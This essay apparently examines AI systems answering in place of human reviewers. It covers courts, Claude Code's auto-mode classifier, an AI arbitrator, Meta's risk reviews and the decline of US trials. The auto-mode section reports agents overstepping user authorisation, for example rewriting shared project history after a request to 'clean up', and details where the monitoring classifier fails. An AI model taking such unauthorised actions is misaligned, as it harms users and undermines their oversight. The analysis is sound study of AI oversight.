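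All three appeal judges left the children where they were. Two of them saw no need to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, called AI the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she did not find that the acting judge had used it, because he had not yet had a chance to respond. She referred his conduct to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers.

Opperman wrote that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she "would not have hesitated" to find a breach of section 34 of the constitution, which entitles people to have legal disputes decided in a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal. She said a judgment must reflect the judge's considered view, and a judge who hands the decision to a robot breaks the oath of office. She had looked for reported cases in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States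 in which a judge had delegated the outcome to generative AI, and found none.

This objection applies even if the machine is accurate. Christiano defends predicted review because a good predictor gives the answer the human would have given. For Opperman, a litigant has a right to have a judge consider the case, and deciding it by a perfect forecast of the judge's ruling would still violate that right. In the acting judge's case, for example, Opperman considered the dispute afresh, using real authorities, and reached the same result as he had. Although his order was correct, she thought his judgment called for an investigation.

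Earlier that month, India's Supreme Court had gone further, holding that a ruling that relies on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if those precedents did not affect the outcome. Opperman quotes the passage but did not follow it. The Indian rule gives judges a stronger reason to check their sources, but in *FJL v TGO* it would have prolonged the uncertainty for two children whose schooling the court could settle at once.

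Opperman's remark offers limited protection against predicted review. *The right to a human judge*, by the law firm Webber Wentzel, explains that the remark isn't binding because the outcome did not depend on it. Section 34 also applies to disputes that a court or tribunal can resolve by applying law, and a researcher's application to a hospital ethics committee is not obviously such a dispute.

It also does not settle how much help a judge may accept. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an arbitrator's award as a young assistant in 1999. The losing side challenged the award, but South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld it, saying the test was whether the arbitrator had exercised his own judgement. That test is sensible for a human assistant working under direction, but it is harder to apply when a judge reads an AI system's draft, finds it convincing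 and signs it, because even she may not know whether she would have reached the same conclusion alone.

Enforcement is the greater difficulty. The father's lawyers suspected AI only because of a made-up case. A system that cited real cases correctly would leave no such clue. Webber Wentzel points out that South African judges' deliberations are confidential and that courts presume judges keep their oath, so a litigant would need strong evidence that is almost impossible to get. According to media reports the firm cites, the judiciary's unpublished draft policy would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI. Disclosure would at least let a litigant know there was something to challenge, but naming the tool would not show how much of the reasoning was the judge's own.

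## Systems now in use that answer in a reviewer's place

Judge Opperman's objection to machine decisions in court doesn't apply to approving an AI agent's commands or clearing new features of an app, and software already gives many of these approvals in place of programmers and privacy specialists. The best-measured example is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### How a classifier took over from permission prompts

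Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. But about 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

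Users behaved differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some may have rejected a plan only because they wanted the job done another way, so the figure doesn't measure how often they caught dangers. But it suggests that people still use their judgement when a question is worth thinking about, which is a reason to send a review body a few substantial questions instead of many trivial ones.

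In auto mode, a classifier decides in the user's place. The classifier is a language model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. A quick first pass stops anything doubtful. A slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one stopped, and releases most of the harmless actions.
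3. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for manual approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision.

From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team subscriptions started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would also start in auto mode by default.

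Auto mode relies only partly on predicting the user's answer. Its classifier applies more than twenty rules about harmful actions, such as deleting stored data in bulk, and also checks whether the user's messages authorised what the agent is about to do. Only the authorisation check resembles such a prediction. Predicting clicks alone would not be enough, because a program that approved everything would match users' answers 97% of the time and never stop anything.

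Authorisation is also what the classifier most often gets wrong. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but each rewrite made it worse overall.

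### What 1,053 testers missed

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which ran the sessions. The testers worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

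The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89% of the same ones. Anthropic gives the totals and the cases in which only one of the two caught the command. The other two cells follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

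The bottom rows show how much people would add as a backstop. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If they had checked everything the classifier let through, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. Perhaps the commands that the classifier missed also looked harmless to people.

The testers also got worse as they saw more prompts. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This is fatigue or habit rather than deskilling, because nobody forgets within a session what a dangerous command looks like. Sending fewer prompts would not have been enough to make the testers good reviewers, since they missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start.

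Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people trust auto mode, so the study's design deserves some scrutiny. The testers risked nothing of their own, and a developer whose customer database was at risk might well look harder. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random moment. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

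The more important limit is that the study compares the classifier with people who click through prompts. Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and concedes that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks each action.

Evidence from real use agrees with the study but is weaker. In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and a language model did the grading.

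None of this measures what happens to users after months in auto mode. They might pay more attention to prompts once prompts are rare, as the testers did early in their sessions. But a prompt after three blocks in a row comes at a difficult moment, and the user may not have followed the work for an hour. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same problem when they took over from the machine only after something had gone wrong.

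### An AI arbitrator without a known award

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private arbitrator's ruling, called an award, instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers such cases, offers an AI system that drafts the award. The association opened the system in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, according to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports that the association trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards and limits it to claims of up to $25,000.

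The parties upload their arguments and evidence and correct the AI's summaries of them. The system then identifies the key issues, analyses each one and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews this work, revises it where necessary and signs the award. The parties never see the draft or the analysis, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the award or signed it unchanged.

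Because a person rules on every case, this is very strong advice rather than predicted review. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) reports that the association's technology chief described the idea as "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates its output. In other statements the association calls human judgement central. Both descriptions fit the procedure, and which is more accurate depends on how much of the AI's output arbitrators change. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will come to validate conclusions the system has already reached.

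The American Arbitration Association's slides *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026) list two ways it checks the system's accuracy. Before the launch, it compared the system's output with completed cases. That is a fair test if those cases were not in the training data, because human arbitrators had decided them without seeing a draft. Since the launch, it has also monitored the edits that arbitrators make to the drafts. Edits are much weaker evidence, because every award that follows a draft is a contaminated decision. The association could instead ask a second arbitrator to decide some of the same disputes without a draft. This would be expensive for claims under $25,000, but the association would learn more from a few dozen such decisions than from thousands of edits.

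There may be no awards to monitor yet. The system had not produced any by March 2026, partly because both parties must agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's article *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). No report of a first award seems to have appeared since, although arbitration is usually confidential and one could have gone unannounced. The association's advertised savings of 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost therefore come from early testing, not from decided disputes.

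Low take-up may have causes other than distrust of AI judges, which surveys have measured directly. The system covers a narrow class of small disputes, and existing contracts that provide for arbitration by the association do not automatically include it. Lawyers also have a reason to wait, because as of May 2026 no court had decided whether such an award is enforceable, as the National Law Review noted.

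Suttle reports that, in a separate case, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that seemed to be largely the work of AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, about a Canadian ruling of this kind, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without an obvious sign such as an invented source. South African litigants would face the same difficulty.

The association's second product, the Resolution Simulator, is closer to predicted review. One party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides and receives a nonbinding simulated decision, with no human arbitrator involved. The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* gives August 2026 as the planned launch date for commercial and construction disputes. If a company settles because of a simulated decision, it has acted on a forecast of what an arbitrator would say, and no arbitrator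 hears the dispute.

In Landes and Posner's terms, the simulator could reduce the supply of new rulings, though perhaps by less than a predictor shared by both sides would. Each party describes the dispute in its own way, so a builder and a client could get different forecasts and still disagree.

### Meta's internal risk reviews

Until 2025, specialists at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, assessed nearly every new feature before launch for risks such as breaches of privacy or harm to children. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), an article for the American broadcaster NPR based on internal documents, reported that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, the team developing a feature fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must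 do about them. People review a project if it involves a new kind of risk or if the team asks them to.

Meta disputed part of this. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, said that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta", according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that people write rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the rules don't cover goes to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the disagreement was mainly about who counts as the decision-maker. Meta also told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions. But the documents showed it considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people, and Sherman named AI governance and youth protection among the first areas the process would cover.

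Meta has since moved further in the direction that NPR described. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, as The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reported. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that some areas no longer needed as many roles, according to People Matters. In March 2026, Protti wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that AI now does a first pass in most cases, while experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on new and serious problems. He wrote that the aim is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". By June, Meta was also moving more of its reviews of posts and advertisements to language models, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

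Meta's reviewers are unlikely to lose their skill from lack of work. Protti puts the caseload at tens of thousands of reviews a year, so even a tenth of that would give a smaller team regular practice.

Reviewers may lose sight of the cases that matter. The teams developing features help decide which projects a person reviews, and Meta judges those teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to make privacy a priority. A team that doesn't realise its feature could expose teenagers' locations will probably fill in a questionnaire that makes the feature look safe. The software then approves it, and no reviewer learns that the problem existed. Audits of a random sample would catch some of these cases. Meta says it audits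 automated decisions, but it gives no figure for how often the auditors disagree with them.

The job cuts resemble an early step in the decline that *Gradual Disempowerment* would predict for a body whose labour its organisation no longer needs. There is no public evidence that the remaining reviewers have become worse or that management now ignores them. Current and former employees told NPR that Meta must carry out privacy reviews under its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, so it can't simply abolish them. But that requirement doesn't determine how many of the reviews people do.

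### How well models reproduce judges' rulings

Judges can't easily write their standards down in advance as Meta's staff did, so a system that replaced them would have to learn from their rulings. In 2023, Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and concluded that only about 7% really predicted court decisions. Many of the others used text written after the court had ruled, such as its own account of the facts. A judge who has decided to evict a tenant will tend to describe the facts in a way that supports the eviction, which can make the software seem more accurate than it would be before the ruling. Daniel Katz and two colleagues (2017) used only information available before each ruling and predicted about 70% of US Supreme Court outcomes correctly.

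That method is older than today's language models. Researchers have mostly tested these models by asking them to decide a case themselves instead. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. The judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. According to Suttle's summary, Posner and Saran conclude that the model is a competent judge that applies precedent correctly. *Silicon Formalism*, their 2026 follow-up with GPT-5, likewise found that the model followed the law more closely than the judges did.

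An AI can judge cases competently and still be poor at predicting how human judges will rule. GPT-4o's ruling would have been a bad forecast of what those 31 judges would do, because it wasn't affected by the things that influenced them, including sympathy. Anyone who wanted to replace them would have to choose between a system that copies their rulings, sympathy included, and one that applies the law more strictly. The stricter system isn't clearly better. Virginia's judges departed from their risk scores to spare young offenders, which many people would call mercy rather than error. A system that leaves out such departures replaces the review body's standards instead of predicting its decisions.

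Models are also inconsistent. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) put 500 hard legal questions to several leading models and found that the same model often reached different conclusions from the same facts and law. This is alarming in a single ruling, but it could be useful for predicted review. A system can answer each question ten times and send the case to the review body whenever its answers differ, which is where a new human ruling would improve it most. This method would not catch cases where the model is consistently wrong.

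Suttle and the computer scientist David Lillis tested whether models side with whoever argues better. They used real appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States on which the judges had disagreed. Four language models of varying quality wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or configurations acted as judge. The researchers assigned the advocates at random and repeated the process 24,000 times, so a preference for one advocate could not come from the merits of the cases. The stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. When the best advocate faced the worst, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judging model.

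This partly answers Pasquale and Cashwell's complaint that prediction leaves no room for persuasion. Language models respond to new arguments, perhaps too readily. Nobody knows whether human judges are harder to sway, because Suttle and Lillis didn't test any. And in cases that split real judges, it is not unreasonable for the better argument to win.

Predicted review could make the problem worse, because often only one side argues its case. A researcher who applies to a hospital's ethics committee writes the whole application, and no one writes on behalf of the patients. If good writing can help an application get a favourable prediction, researchers will learn to write for the predictor. A committee member who reads forty protocols a week might recognise the technique, but she is less likely to if she sees only two a year.

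### Why a prediction might beat a tired reviewer

These weaknesses count against predicted review only if human reviewers do better, and Anthropic's testers did far worse than the software. People don't give their full attention to most of the decisions they nominally review, so the realistic alternative to a prediction is often a quick look from someone who has already approved dozens of other things that day.

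A good predictor may even follow a reviewer's own standards more closely than she does. Suppose a member of an ethics committee has clear standards but is always in a hurry, so she decides 15% of applications differently from how she would after a day's thought. If her mistakes are random, a system that learns from her rulings will mostly pick up her standards, because random mistakes form no pattern for it to learn. Suppose the system departs from her considered judgement in 5% of cases, independently of her own mistakes. By her own standards, it then makes a third as many mistakes as she does. Yet it will match her actual rulings only about 82% of the time, because it also differs from her rulings in most of the cases she gets wrong. A hospital that judged the system by that figure might reject it and keep the less reliable reviewer.

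Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of New York judges that served the judges' goals better than the judges did, which suggests that a predictor can, in practice, improve on the people it models. A predictor also applies the same standard to the last application of the day as to the first, and it gives researchers an answer within the hour instead of after two months. Patients who need the treatment benefit from the faster answer too.

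The argument fails if the reviewer's mistakes follow a pattern. Anthropic's testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so a system trained to copy their clicks would have learned to approve dangerous commands. Christiano's proposal avoids this by predicting what a person would say after taking as long as they need. On this view, the system must consult people rarely so that they have time to make rulings careful enough to learn from.

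The system still needs people who can produce those careful rulings, and they are scarce even at a company with Anthropic's resources. Anthropic's collection of real actions that went too far had only 52 examples, each found because an employee refused a command or someone noticed the problem afterwards. Anthropic will need new examples as the software improves and the work changes, and they will have to come from people who now see far fewer prompts.

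## What happened to courts when settlement replaced most trials

Software has answered in place of human reviewers for only a few years, too short a time to show what happens to the reviewers. American civil courts offer a much longer record. Parties there have long settled disputes on terms that reflect what a court would probably do, and federal trials have become rare.

### Bargaining over what a judge would say

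The best-known account of this practice concerns divorce. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) cited estimates that fewer than 10% of divorcing couples took a dispute to court. The others bargained without a judge, and each spouse's leverage depended on the ruling they could expect in court. Suppose the law always gave custody to mothers and two weekends a month to fathers. A father who wanted more time would have to offer something for it, such as money, because the mother could get the standard arrangement by going to court.

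In predicted review, too, people act on a forecast and the court or committee seldom rules. But a settlement reflects the likely ruling less accurately than a good predictor's forecast would. Mnookin and Kornhauser point out that it also depends on what each parent wants, how each feels about risk, who can better bear the cost and strain of a lawsuit, and who bluffs. A mother who dreads a hearing may give up weekends that any judge would have given her. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced people, treats the extent of the law's effect on such negotiations as an open question.

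The cases that still reach a judge are an odd selection. According to Mnookin and Kornhauser, couples go to court out of spite, because they can't stand negotiating, because a bluff went too far, because they overestimate their chances, or because they are fighting over something they can't divide. Few of these reasons depend much on whether the law needs clarifying. A family court can be busy with bitter divorces and still get few of the cases that would help it work out what custody law should be.

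### The fall in the number of trials

The official figures for federal civil cases come from U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*:

| Year | Cases ended | Ended during or after a trial | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 213,429 | 9,263 | 4.3% |
| 1995 | 229,325 | 7,443 | 3.2% |
| 2005 | 270,973 | 3,899 | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 274,362 | 2,968 | 1.1% |
| 2020 | 270,902 | 1,365 | 0.5% |
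| 2025 | 407,379 | 1,681 | 0.4% |

Trials fell by 82% while the number of cases nearly doubled. The courts changed their counting method in 2015, so earlier years are not strictly comparable with later ones, but trials have fallen by another 43% since then.

Mass litigation does swell the 2025 total. The Northern District of Florida closed 149,259 cases that year and held trials in 11 of them, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Terminated, by District and Action Taken*. Most of these cases were probably part of the mass litigation over military earplugs. *MDL Cases Soar*, published by the dispute resolution institute CPR, quotes a judiciary report that people filed 23,624 earplug cases in the district in one year and 15 in the next. Without Northern Florida, 1,670 of 258,120 cases, or 0.65%, ended in a trial. Leaving out the category of personal injury claims that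 contains most of the mass litigation gives a similar share, 0.64%. By either measure, the share has fallen to about a seventh of its 1990 level, rather than a tenth.

Trials were unusual long before 1990. Engstrom (2018), in *The Diminished Trial*, puts the share of cases that went to trial at roughly 20% in 1938, and George and Yoon, in *The Visible Trial*, put it at 12% in both 1950 and 1962. The number of trials still grew for a time, because the number of cases grew faster than the share fell. Engstrom counts 5,802 civil trials in 1962, 11,625 in 1983 and 2,781 in 2016, so a judge appointed in the early 1980s could have seen nearly the whole fall in the number of trials during one career.

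Efforts to reverse the decline have failed. In 2002 the American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, launched a project on the "vanishing trial", and many judges and lawyers suggested ways to encourage trials. George and Yoon found that the number of trials still fell, from 41,355 in the 2000s to 24,188 in the 2010s. *The Decline in Federal Civil Trials* (Judicature, 2016) presents views from the profession through an invented conversation. In it, a judge admits that courts pushed people to settle when dockets were crowded. He says that most judges now welcome trials, "but still the cases settle". By then companies had found private arbitration, and many lawyers had built their practices around settling. Similarly, a committee that gives up its cases during a busy period may be unable to get them back just by announcing that it has time again.

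### Whether judges and lawyers have lost skill

Marc Galanter, who led the data analysis for the bar association's project, also measured each judge's trial work. According to his figures, cited in *So What?* (Landsman, 2004), the average federal judge had 39 trials or similar events in 1963 and a third as many, about 13, in 2002. That is still more than one a month, so these judges got far more practice than a committee that sits twice a year.

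Trial work has become scarcer since then. Federal judges completed 20,433 civil and criminal trials in 1990 and 10,151 in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Civil and Criminal Trials Completed*. As U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Lengths of Civil and Criminal Trials Completed* explains, these totals include hearings on restraining orders and other contested proceedings with evidence, so they can't be compared with Galanter's. Most of the decline was in jury trials, which fell by 74%, from 9,826 to 2,556.

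Judges have also lost practice at the longest trials. Engstrom reports that 90 federal civil trials lasted 20 days or more in 1983, but only 13 did in 2016. At the 2016 rate, an average district among the 94 federal districts would hold such a trial about once in seven years. Meanwhile, the share of trials that lasted a single day rose from 46% to 54%. A judge can therefore get regular practice at short hearings but almost none at managing a jury through a month of expert testimony.

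These figures measure practice, and the claim that skill has declined rests on testimony. Landsman writes that lawyers' courtroom skills have eroded, but infers this from their lack of opportunities. *The Decrease in Trials & the Effect on Competence* (Morris, 2026) relies mainly on the opinions of lawyers and judges, including Chief Justice Warren Burger, who complained of trial lawyers who prepared badly and could not frame a question or cross-examine a witness. Morris takes Burger's complaint from an article published in 1982, when the number of federal trials was near its peak. Senior lawyers evidently thought poorly of their colleagues' trial skills before the number of trials collapsed, so similar complaints today are weak evidence of a decline.

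No study seems to have compared the trial skills of today's judges or lawyers with those of their predecessors. Such a comparison would be hard because a lawyer from 1983 and one from 2025 can't argue before the same jury. Researchers could instead have experienced judges score present-day lawyers in identical mock trials, then compare those who have tried many cases with those who have tried few. Any difference in scores might still reflect talent rather than practice, since talented lawyers may get more trials.

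The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people prepare less for an event they don't expect. Morris describes a Louisiana lawyer who admitted that he had not prepared for a trial because he did not believe the case would go to one. The state's supreme court suspended him for six months in 2003. He may have been able to prepare. Members of a committee that rules on one application in a thousand could likewise neglect their reading because they don't expect to need it, even if they had lost no skill.

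Lawyers' inexperience with trials may also affect settlements. Morris cites the view that lawyers who have never tried a case have trouble judging whether an offer is better than a trial, and the trial lawyer in *Judicature*'s conversation says that such lawyers hesitate to go to court. If so, the shortage of trials makes lawyers more likely to avoid them, which reduces the number of trials further. This reluctance would not affect an AI predictor, but the predictor would have fewer rulings to learn from.

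### Forecasts with fewer verdicts behind them

Lawyers estimate what a case is worth partly from what juries have awarded in similar ones. Engstrom argues that the few remaining trials therefore have an outsized effect on settlements. Fewer trials also make estimates of the average award less precise, because the margin of error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases behind it. By a rough calculation, an estimate from one year's federal trials would have had a margin of error about 2.3 times as large in 2025 as in 1990, if awards varied as much in both years.

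Lawyers can partly make up for this by using verdicts from earlier years, although those may no longer reflect what juries think, and by looking at state courts, which handle perhaps 98% of civil litigation. But state trials are disappearing too. Engstrom cites data from 24 jurisdictions in which juries resolved between 0.05% and 0.5% of civil cases in 2016.

It is not known whether settlements have become less predictable as a result. No study seems to have tracked how much settlements of similar cases vary as verdicts become scarcer, and many settlements are confidential. Under Landes and Posner's theory, less reliable forecasts should lead to more trials. Trials are still far rarer than in 1990, so either the two sides' forecasts haven't diverged much, or the cost and risk of a trial lead them to settle anyway.

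Predictable settlements could also be wrong. In an invented example, lawyers in one city settle a certain back injury for about $80,000 because the last fifty such injuries settled for about that much. That figure came from verdicts that are now 20 years old, and a jury today would award $150,000. Lawyers treat each new settlement as more evidence for the old figure, and each injured worker unknowingly loses about $70,000. An AI system trained on those settlements would predict the next one almost perfectly but greatly underestimate what a jury would award.

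### Law that nobody gets to revise

*Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) is the classic argument that settlement harms the law itself. Fiss, a Yale law professor, was responding to a movement that wanted judges and law schools to promote settlement. He argued that its supporters treated courts as a way to resolve quarrels between neighbours. In his view, judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the values in the constitution and statutes and to bring reality into line with them. Judges have to wait for someone to bring a case, so they lose a chance to do this job when the parties settle. Landes and Posner would describe this as lost investment in precedent, but Fiss was more concerned that peace between the parties can leave an injustice in place.

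One of Fiss's examples closely resembles predicted review. In a class action, one lawsuit covers a group that may number in the hundreds of thousands. A judge has to approve any settlement but can't ask every member whether they agree. Instead, she compares the deal with the judgment she thinks a full trial would have produced, which Fiss wrote has "never in fact been entered, but only imagined". She is forecasting her own court's decision, and her information is poor because both sides now want the deal approved and neither will point out its faults.

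Settlement also leaves little record of the facts. In 1920 the US government and the big meatpacking companies agreed on a set of restrictions that governed the industry for almost half a century. When companies asked to relax them, a judge had to decide in 1960 whether the original danger had passed. There had been no trial, so no court had established what the danger was, and he had to reconstruct it. An ethics committee would have the same difficulty if it had to reconsider a type of study that its predictor had approved for years, because its files would contain many approvals but no findings of its own about the risks.

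Fiss offered arguments and examples but did not measure how much law settlement kept courts from making. Gilles (2016), in *The Day Doctrine Died*, tried to be more concrete about private arbitration, which many companies require of their customers and employees by contract. According to Allan Erbsen's Jotwell review, she imagines every dispute in some field going to arbitrators who apply the existing rules and publish no reasons, so that no case could change those rules.

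Gilles then looked at recent court decisions on antitrust, consumer protection and employment discrimination. Many had changed the law in some way, and many were between parties who had a contract with each other. If those contracts had required arbitration, courts would not have made those decisions. She predicted that in whole categories of law, including consumer law, employment law and much of antitrust, the courts' development of the law "will cease".

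Ten years later, federal courts still receive many such cases. In 2025 plaintiffs filed 14,540 employment discrimination cases, 9,726 consumer credit cases and 591 antitrust cases, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Commenced, Terminated, and Pending*. Trials in these fields are very rare. Among private lawsuits under federal law, trials ended 98 of 10,185 employment cases, 19 of 8,410 consumer credit cases and 6 of 607 antitrust cases, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. But judges can develop the law without a trial, so these cases can still produce precedents. The counts don't show how many other disputes went to arbitration, or whether those disputes raised questions that no court has since had a chance to answer.

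Erbsen had anticipated something like this. He expected the law's development to slow rather than stop, because some disputes involve no contract, government agencies can sue when individuals can't, and lawyers who want to change a rule can search for a case that arbitration doesn't cover. He also noted that there is no obvious way to tell how many cases a court needs, or how varied they must be, to keep its rules up to date. This is a serious problem for anyone who has to set a consultation rate.

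The legal scholar Glover argues that companies can use arbitration contracts to make many legal claims worthless in practice, and so in effect rewrite the law that applies to them. These claims disappear altogether, whereas the settling parties Fiss describes at least had a claim worth paying for. When a customer never complains, neither a court nor a predictor gets any sign that something is wrong.

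### Judges who rule without holding a trial

George and Yoon think that all this attention to trials misses most of what judges do. They examined about ten million federal civil cases filed from 1980 to 2019:

| How the case ended | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Dismissal | 38% |
| Judgment without a trial | 29% |
| Settlement reported to the court | 21% |
| Transfer to another court or an agency | 10% |
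| Trial | 2% |

Some researchers conclude that judges adjudicated over 60% of cases through dismissals and pretrial judgments, so settlement was less common than people often assume. Judges also influence many settlements through their rulings. A plaintiff who loses a ruling on whether her expert may testify, for example, learns that her case is weaker than she thought and may accept an offer. On this view, a court's main job is to give the parties information about their case, and a trial is only the most visible way to do it.

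The 60% figure overstates how often judges assessed cases. It includes cases that plaintiffs dropped voluntarily (9% of all cases), cases that defendants lost by not responding (6%), cases that plaintiffs abandoned (3%) and dismissals for unspecified reasons (15%). Some of the voluntary dismissals may be unreported settlements. Rulings on pretrial motions are the clearest examples of a judge assessing a case. They ended 13.6% of cases, which is still about 1.36 million, or six times as many as trials ended.

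Federal judges have therefore had plenty of practice at legal analysis, and they often publish their reasons. When an appellate judge in *Judicature*'s conversation worries about the development of the law, the trial lawyer replies that judges are producing more written opinions than ever. This is a good answer to the fear that the law will stagnate for lack of rulings, but a weaker answer to worries about judges' skill, because reading a motion gives a judge no practice at deciding which of two witnesses to believe.

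Some of these rulings also depend on knowing what happens at trials. To end a case by summary judgment, a judge must decide that no reasonable jury could find for the losing side. A judge who sees a jury every other year has much less experience to draw on than one who sees several a year. The cases she ends this way also never reach a jury, so no verdict can show that she was wrong.

Courts are a limited guide to the effects of predicted review because judges still do so much work on their cases. If researchers found that federal judges were as skilled as ever, that would be weak evidence that skills would last on a committee that never sees most of its cases. Evidence of a decline would be more worrying, since it would mean that people can lose part of a skill even while doing closely related work all day.

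### How settlement differs from predicted review

People who settle a case consent to the outcome, which makes it easier to accept as fair even if a court would have decided differently. A researcher whose application an AI system refuses has not consented. But Fiss doubted how freely people settle. An injured worker who needs money for rent may take less than his claim is worth, and a rich defendant can lower its offer by whatever a trial would cost the worker. A predictor could be fairer here if it forecasts what a court would decide after hearing both sides properly, because the worker's need for money should then make no difference to the result.

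Consent also protects only the people who give it. Divorcing parents can bargain away time or money that matters to their children, so judges are formally required to check agreements about custody. Mnookin and Kornhauser found that courts mostly rubber-stamped them. In one study of Connecticut courts, the average hearing on an uncontested divorce took four minutes, and in an English study, courts changed where the child would live in only 0.6% of uncontested cases. A judge can't find out in four minutes whether parents have made sensible arrangements, as most may well have, particularly when neither parent wants to raise a problem. Patients in a medical study are in much the same position as these children if the researcher and the hospital are both happy with a predicted approval.

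Thousands of lawyers make the forecasts behind settlements, so their errors differ and some disagreements still reach a court. A single predictor, or lawyers who all relied on the same AI model, would repeat the same error in every case.

Either side can normally refuse to settle and insist on a ruling. Even if hardly anyone does, the possibility discourages insulting offers, because they may lead to a trial. The right is less useful to someone who can't afford a lawyer, and arbitration contracts remove it altogether. Under predicted review, the equivalent is a right to demand a human hearing, which only helps people who know they have lost.

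Predicted review could give a court a more representative set of cases than settlement does. George and Yoon describe a worry among defenders of trials that the cases courts decide are a skewed sample, because people who lack money or want privacy stay away. Christiano's coin flip would choose cases for trial at random, which no American court does, and the court's decisions would gradually cover the whole range of disputes.

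It is hard to get people to argue those cases properly. In Christiano's design, the system acts first and the human answer can come much later. By then, a researcher whose study was predicted to be approved has already started it, and she has as little reason to reveal its weaknesses as Fiss's settling parties had to criticise their own deal. A committee that reviews a random sample would need someone whose job is to argue against the study.

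## Constitutional and parliamentary powers of review that are rarely used

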